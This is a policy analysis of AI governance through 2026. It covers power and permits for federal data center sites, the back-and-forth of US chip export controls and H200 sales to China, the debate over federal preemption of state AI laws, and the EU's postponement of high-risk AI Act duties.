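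Power has been harder to secure than land for data centers on federal sites. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* (2026) found that nearly every candidate site lacks enough existing generation for a gigawatt-scale data center, and that supplying the power can cost about as much as building the data center. At the federal site in Paducah, Kentucky, the energy company NextEra plans 2 gigawatts of new gas power, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Private-sector data center plans advance for Paducah and Savannah River sites*. RAND also recommended formal guidelines on who is responsible for security at federal sites, which suggests that this question, which Biden's order tried to answer, is unresolved again.

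### What a fast permit is worth when everyone can get one

A company will accept safety conditions in exchange for a faster permit if the conditions cost less than the saved time is worth. Suppose a special permit carries conditions that cost $200 million for a 100-megawatt data center, but gets it running a year sooner than an ordinary permit would. That year is worth $550 million in the Carnegie model, so the owner should accept. If a new law speeds up ordinary permits until the special one saves only three months, worth $178 million, the owner should refuse.

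Under the 2026 permitting act, developers can sue an agency that is late with a federal environmental review, so officials can no longer withhold a permit until a company agrees to have its models tested. The companies that most dislike testing were always the most likely to choose private land, and they now have even less reason to consider a federal site.

The government still has other things to offer. Grid connections remain slow, and in early 2025 the largest maker of gas turbines had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. IFP noted that the president can order manufacturers to fill defense-related orders first. Priority stays valuable because not every buyer can have it, but granting it makes other buyers wait longer for turbines, perhaps including a utility trying to keep household bills down.

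Conditions on power would also be easier to enforce before a data center opens than afterward. An agency can refuse to deliver a turbine to a company that hasn't secured its computers. Once the data center is running, the agency would have to cut off its power or end its lease, which few officials would do over a missed evaluation. Penalties that increase with each violation would be a more credible threat.

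### The case for selling chips to China and the case against

Export controls are meant to limit China's access to computing power. Their main value for reducing catastrophic risk is that American developers could slow down without losing their lead. In his plan for pacing AI development, Amodei calls for coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The United States and China have taken a small step toward coordination by agreeing on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

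Supporters of chip sales to China want American companies to earn the money and keep their Chinese customers. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, argued that shutting American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in January 2026 that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

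US policy on chip exports has changed direction several times. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) and *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*, a Romanian account of the controls, describe these changes.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | Biden adds chips that companies had designed to fall just under the limits |
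| January 2025 | Biden's AI Diffusion Rule extends licensing worldwide |
| April 2025 | Trump stops sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China |
| May 2025 | Trump says the government won't enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | Trump allows H20 sales again |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the more powerful H200 |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to review H200 applications case by case |
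| November 2026 | BIS restricts Chinese companies' use of chips abroad, and Nvidia stops shipping H200s to China |

The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips. Under the January 2026 rule, China could receive at most half as many H200s as American customers bought, independent testers in the United States had to check the chips, and the US government collected a 25% tariff when they passed through the country. None of the main conditions concerned the safety of the models that Chinese companies would build with them, and American officials would have struggled to verify such a condition.

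HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026) reports that BIS had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD by May 11, 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had applied for. An H200 does about as many operations a second as an H100, so the approved chips have roughly half the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. That supports critics' warnings that the sales could erode the American lead.

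Few of the chips arrived. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, and that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China. By November, several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 each. Running at 25% of their top speed, 100,000 chips would pass California's compute threshold for a frontier model in about a month and a half, while 10,000 would take 15 months.

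The main obstacle was Beijing, which restricted imports to encourage Chinese companies to buy domestic processors. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China that Nvidia reported for the quarter that ended in October, which would be only $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the normal price. Nvidia may not have counted most of the chips as sales, or the estimate may be too high.

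China's refusal suggests that Huang was right that American chips threaten Chinese chipmakers, since Beijing would otherwise have no need to keep them out. But it also means that the United States can't win back the Chinese market just by allowing sales. James reports that Chinese chips have already taken over much of that market.

The United States gained little money from the exchange. If the 25% tariff applied to all $2.4 billion, the government collected about $600 million in the quarter. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips but gave no reason. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* also reports that the administration never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell its newer Blackwell chips.

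Controls may also cost Nvidia less than its lost sales suggest. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November restrictions on chips abroad could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for Nvidia's advanced chips. Kress had reason to reassure investors, but this expectation is plausible while chips are scarce. If demand falls, each lost sale to China will cost Nvidia more.

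How much safety a lead provides depends on how developers use it. A Chinese developer that doubled its compute could reach its next large training run about five months sooner, at the rate frontier training compute has been growing. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so export controls that prevented the doubling would protect a large part of it. But the controls don't require any American company to spend those months on safety. If the companies all keep racing one another, the controls serve national security but do little to pace AI development.

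### Smuggling and rented computing power

Chips are small and expensive, which makes them attractive to smugglers. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a cofounder, over an alleged scheme to illegally send about $2.5 billion worth of American technology to China. The case makes Huang's earlier claim that there was no evidence of smuggling hard to defend, though one case can't show how much smuggling goes on.

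Chinese companies could also legally avoid the controls by renting computing power in countries such as Singapore, where data centers grew quickly after Trump decided not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS now requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s or H200s.

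The limit is strict enough to prevent frontier training at a single site. With 750 chips, a company would need about 17 years to reach California's threshold. The rule adds together data centers that share work, but a company could still rent small amounts of computing power from many unconnected ones. That would work poorly for training a large model but could be adequate for running finished models or for small experiments.

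The companies involved do much of the checking. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of how a foreign data center checks who owns its customers. The rule can also cover chips already installed if the data center later starts serving Chinese companies. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need a license too, with an exception for American companies that report them.

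The rule may not survive in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to tell companies that renting out computing power was outside its rules. BIS had also urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the authority. A data center operator could cite both in a challenge to the rule.

Officials also disagree with one another. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation. Earlier in the year, Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip exports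 to China, which would make it harder for one president to reverse policy suddenly.

### State laws in return for federal ones

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Supporters say companies can't grow quickly if they must follow 50 different sets of AI rules. Opponents point out that the only binding American safety rules for frontier developers are state laws, so canceling them without a replacement would leave only voluntary promises.

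Congress first considered preempting state AI laws without replacing them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most of these laws. The Senate's version used federal broadband money to pressure states, but in July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funds. An executive order can only direct officials to sue or to use powers that Congress has already given them, so it can't cancel a state law. The order didn't stop New York's governor from signing the RAISE Act later that month, or Illinois from passing its own law on frontier models in 2026.

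The June 2026 draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan called the Great American AI Act, which led to the FRONTIER Act, was the first serious attempt to exchange preemption of state laws for federal duties on developers. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits twice a year, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). These duties would also expire after three years.

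Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written. Its biggest advantage over state laws was that federal officials could write detailed rules. California can't do much about a company that publishes a vague safety framework, as Bullock says xAI has done, but the Commerce Department could set a minimum standard. The department could also stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, which Illinois is poorly equipped to do.

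But the draft didn't clearly require developers to fix the problems auditors found. The timing also favored developers, because federal officials would have to write rules and license auditors before audits could begin. If that took 18 months and preemption started at once, states would give up their laws for three years in exchange for 18 months of audits.

Bullock worried most about laws that states hadn't written yet. California's proposed cap on how much compute companies can give AI systems that do AI research would regulate development directly, so the draft would probably have blocked it. States couldn't easily avoid preemption by rewording their laws. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. Bullock expects judges to treat AI laws similarly, and thinks some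 child-safety laws for chatbots might also be preempted if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

The claim about growth is weakest for the laws that the draft most clearly targeted. Bullock describes the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical, so a developer can meet most of them with the same documents. Their main duties also fall on a few very large companies. Other state laws reach many more businesses, such as rules on how companies use chatbots with customers. These mostly apply after a model's release, and DLA Piper expected many of them to remain in force. A startup that builds its product on another company's model would therefore gain little from the exchange.

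The main argument for a federal law is about safety as much as growth. In June 2026, officials used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. State laws can't stop officials from improvising in this way, and Bullock argues that without federal legislation officials will keep doing it, with unsuitable legal powers and no fair process for the company.

By December 2026 the proposed exchange had largely disappeared from the leading bills. None of the three that Hashim and colleagues reviewed would override stronger state laws. This protects existing state rules and lets California go further if Congress sets weak standards. It also gives companies that want uniform rules less reason to support the bills. Congress could still offer a narrower exchange, replacing state requirements for frameworks and incident reports with matching federal ones and leaving other state rules in place.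 Bullock would consider that a very reasonable compromise.

### What the European Union postponed

The European Union has relaxed almost the opposite set of rules. Its Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, delays the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The start date for those duties moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

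The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025 on grounds of competitiveness and because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. The Omnibus left the duties for the most capable general-purpose models in place. Their developers still have to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Omnibus also banned AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent.

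The American draft would have displaced state rules for developers but left many rules for users in place. The Omnibus keeps the rules for frontier developers and gives users more time to comply. The European approach fits the evidence on productivity better, because most near-term gains depend on hospitals, banks and other ordinary firms adopting AI. It also gives up little protection against catastrophe. But the delay harms people whom faulty hiring or lending systems treat unfairly before the rules apply.

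A postponement is easy to carry out because nobody has to inspect anything, but it doesn't guarantee the growth that justified it. No company promised to invest more or adopt AI sooner in return. Some may do so anyway because compliance costs less for now. Others may have been waiting for clear standards before buying AI for sensitive work, and the extra 16 months could make them wait longer.
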